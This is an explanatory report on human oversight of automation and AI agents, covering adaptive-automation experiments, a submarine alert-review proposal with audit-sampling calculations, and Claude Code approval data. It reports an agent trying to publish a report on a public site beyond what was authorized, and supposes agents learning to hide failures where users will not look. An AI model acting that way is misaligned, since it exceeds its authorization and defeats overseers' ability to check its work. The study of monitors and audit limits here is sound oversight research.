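In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied how much the automation did and how long it ran. Participants tracked and eliminated targets on a screen while monitoring a second display. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated work. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

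The level of automation affected performance on the main task more than the share of automated time did. Performance was best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of automated time had more effect on how demanding the main task felt and on the second task. People did the second task better when the automation ran for longer. Combining the best level with the best duration did not give the best result.

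O'Hara and Higgins note that the automation followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment was not adaptive in the strict sense. A fixed schedule can return work to the operator just as they get busy. We can therefore learn little about triggers from the results. The results suggest that longer periods of automation could free an analyst for other work. They also suggest that the company shouldn't expect the same change to improve the analyst's understanding of the alerts.

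### A proposal for submarine cyber defence

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system that adjusts review to the reviewer's circumstances. The design is untested, and they call its central claim a "falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

The reviewer is a fire control technician, a sailor who tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons. In the proposal, the technician also watches security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices. The crew cannot clear some of these alerts, so technicians learn to ignore the display. Systems that pass on only the riskiest alerts still do not account for changes in how much attention the reviewer can give them.

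Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's load from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the body. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 vessels nearby, or three manoeuvres in an hour would each count as high load. A separate estimate of cyber exposure would rise when the submarine's outside connections are active. The system can hold back minor alerts during torpedo evasion with no outside connection, because load is high and exposure is low. It should show the technician more during a routine communications period, when load is low and exposure is high.

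The AI writes out its reasoning for each alert. The system estimates the risk from such signs as the AI's confidence and the length of its reasoning, then chooses one of four actions:

- *Automatic handling:* the AI deals with the alert and logs it.
- *Spot check:* the technician checks the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
- *Full audit:* the technician checks all of the reasoning.
- *Escalation:* specialists ashore examine the alert, if the submarine can contact them.

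As the technician's capacity falls, fewer alerts reach the technician, and those that do come as single steps.

The most useful part of the proposal is that it separates load from exposure. A trigger based only on queue length would relax review during an attack as well as during a flood of false alarms. The invented company could require both a long queue and low exposure before letting the AI close more alerts.

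Other parts are less convincing. Conklin and colleagues claim that the conditions that raise the technician's load also cut the submarine off from help, so one variable can represent both. But under their own rules, a deep submarine has low load and no contact with shore, while one at periscope depth has high load but may be able to communicate. They also include alert volume in their estimate of the technician's capacity, despite warning that an attacker could influence it. Finally, they cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so a technician who spot-checks one step of that reasoning could approve a sound explanation for a wrong conclusion.

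Conklin and colleagues worry most about complacency. If the AI handles more alerts whenever the technician is busy, the technician may get used to approving whatever remains, and people become more complacent when they have several tasks. They therefore require the system to keep every automatically handled alert for later audit, and to send the technician some alerts for review even when the rules wouldn't. These forced reviews take up the technician's attention when it is most needed elsewhere. Postponing some of them until the load drops would help, but it would also give any intruder longer to act. Conklin and colleagues don't specify how many alerts to sample, which largely determines what the audits can find.

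### How much an audit finds

Suppose the AI closes 150 alerts in a shift and 2 of them are real intrusions. If the analyst audits 15 at random, the chance that both intrusions are among the 135 unaudited alerts is 135/150 × 134/149, or about 81 per cent. The audit therefore has only about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one intrusion.

| Alerts audited at random | Chance of finding at least one intrusion | Time at 4 minutes each |
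|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19% | 60 minutes |
| 30 | 36% | 120 minutes |
| 70 | 72% | 280 minutes |
| 103 | 90% | 412 minutes |

Seventy audits would leave the analyst no spare time. The figures are for an analyst who recognizes every intrusion in the sample. If the analyst recognizes 90 per cent, the chance with 15 audits drops to about 17 per cent.

Small random audits do better over many shifts. If the AI wrongly closes two intrusions in every shift, 15 audits per shift have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of these mistakes within 15 shifts. The company would learn that the AI has a problem, but probably too late to stop the first intruders.

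An analyst can find more in the same audit time by concentrating on the alerts where intrusions are likely or would do the most harm. For example, if 30 of the 150 closed alerts involve the payroll server, the analyst might audit 12 of those and 3 of the other 120.

| Location of the two missed intrusions | 15 chosen at random | 12 payroll, 3 others |
|---|---|---|
| Both among the payroll alerts | 19% | 65% |
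| One in each group | 19% | 42% |
| Both among the other alerts | 19% | 5% |

The weighted sample is much better if the company has guessed correctly where the danger is, and much worse if it hasn't. An intruder who learns the rule can avoid the payroll server. The company should therefore keep some random audits in every group. It should also choose the groups by something other than the AI's risk rating, because that rating would direct audits away from the intrusions the AI was most confident were harmless.

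Because the sample is weighted, each wrong closure found among the payroll alerts represents 30/12, or 2.5, closed alerts, and each one found among the others represents 120/3, or 40. Adding up the errors without these weights would give a misleading error rate.

The sampling rate can change during operation too. After a software update, the company could double the audits until it has enough results to compare the new version with the old. After finding a wrong closure, the analyst should check other closed alerts on the same account or machine, because one intrusion often produces several alerts.

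### AI agents that run many cycles between checks

An *AI agent* carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files, and using each result to choose the next one. It can complete hundreds of decision cycles while its user does something else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its capabilities. Much of the public data on how people supervise agents is about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

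Users can approve every action, approve a plan, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Approving every action gives the user a chance to stop each mistake, but it can take a lot of time. In a hypothetical case where an agent takes 200 actions and the user thinks about each for 10 seconds, approvals take about 33 minutes.

An operator can approve a whole plan in one longer decision, but the plan can't cover everything that happens later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user could reasonably have approved the upload without anticipating the attempt to publish.

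Monitoring lets the user respond to such surprises, but only if the user notices them in time. The user has time to interrupt reversible work, such as edits to a file that has a saved earlier version, but may not have time to stop a command that deletes a database. It therefore seems best to approve the plan, monitor the reversible work and require separate approval for the few actions that the user couldn't undo. If 4 of the 200 actions are irreversible, reviewing each for a full minute takes the user 4 minutes in total.

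### How often users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to take an action but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for requests as 93 per cent. The posts don't establish that the two figures cover comparable requests, so the difference may not be a trend.

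Like an agreement rate, an approval rate doesn't measure carelessness, because most requests may be safe. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

In a test described in Anthropic's August report, a research vendor paid 1,053 people to work with the agent. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. An AI classifier that automatically checks the agent's actions blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

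The testers' rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

These results come from a company that was promoting the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with code they care about. The classifier's performance also depends on the test. In Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Both posts still recommend human review for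 high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Claude Code's automatic mode is a form of adaptive allocation. After a classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The user must then take over work they may have stopped following long before.

### How approval changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

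The two increases are consistent with people moving from approving actions to monitoring them, which is how Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets them. But users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right times, and users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some of the change may therefore come from users adjusting the settings to suit them.

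*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites an independent study which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions could make plan approval less careful than the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests. The study doesn't provide an approval rate to compare with Anthropic's.

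### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill and awareness to AI agents and add that repeated approvals wear down the attention that supervision needs.

They also suggest that training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training on those approvals could teach the agent to produce more such summaries. An agent that can predict what users won't inspect might also hide its failures there.

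The paper's evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Research on automation, including the takeover experiments, supports the claims about lost awareness and skill, though less firmly for experts. Studies of AI use have found overreliance and weaker critical thinking, and developers have said they find it hard to stay engaged. But the brain activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite examined people writing essays with AI, so it doesn't show that supervising agents makes people worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

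It also helps to separate fatigue from loss of skill. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test happened within a session, and a break might reverse it, whereas supervisors would need practice to regain lost skill. Neither that test nor the paper's other evidence follows the same supervisors for months to see whether they get worse at catching agents' errors.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorize an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support, but counting interruptions doesn't measure whether people catch more errors.

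Mitchell and colleagues answer another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that both are necessary, but point out that people need attention and judgment to use them, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. This reply is persuasive, since even a clear explanation can't help someone who has stopped reading.

The last objection is that people won't need to supervise agents once developers have trained them to behave as intended. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that current rules still require oversight. They add that training based on human preferences depends on people's judgment, which may be getting worse.

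Anthropic's test suggests that an automatic reviewer may catch more dangerous actions than a person, even if the agent remains unreliable. This weakens the case for human approval of routine actions, but people still need to check the reviewer, and random checks can easily miss rare mistakes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions overnight and the reviewer wrongly allows 2, a random check of 100 actions has only about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

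Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies meant mostly to save human attention for decisions that need it. They recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as often, and using planted errors to decide when someone needs a break or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees.

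Planted errors accumulate too slowly to show within a shift that an analyst's review has worsened. Suppose an analyst at the invented desk normally accepts 40 per cent of them. With two per shift, the analyst would accept both in 16 per cent of shifts by chance. A rule that flags seven or more acceptances out of ten over five shifts would give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. If the true rate rose to 70 per cent, the rule would detect the change in only about 65 per cent of five-shift periods. The company should therefore schedule breaks by time worked or number of approvals, and use the planted errors to decide on training and changes to the allocation.
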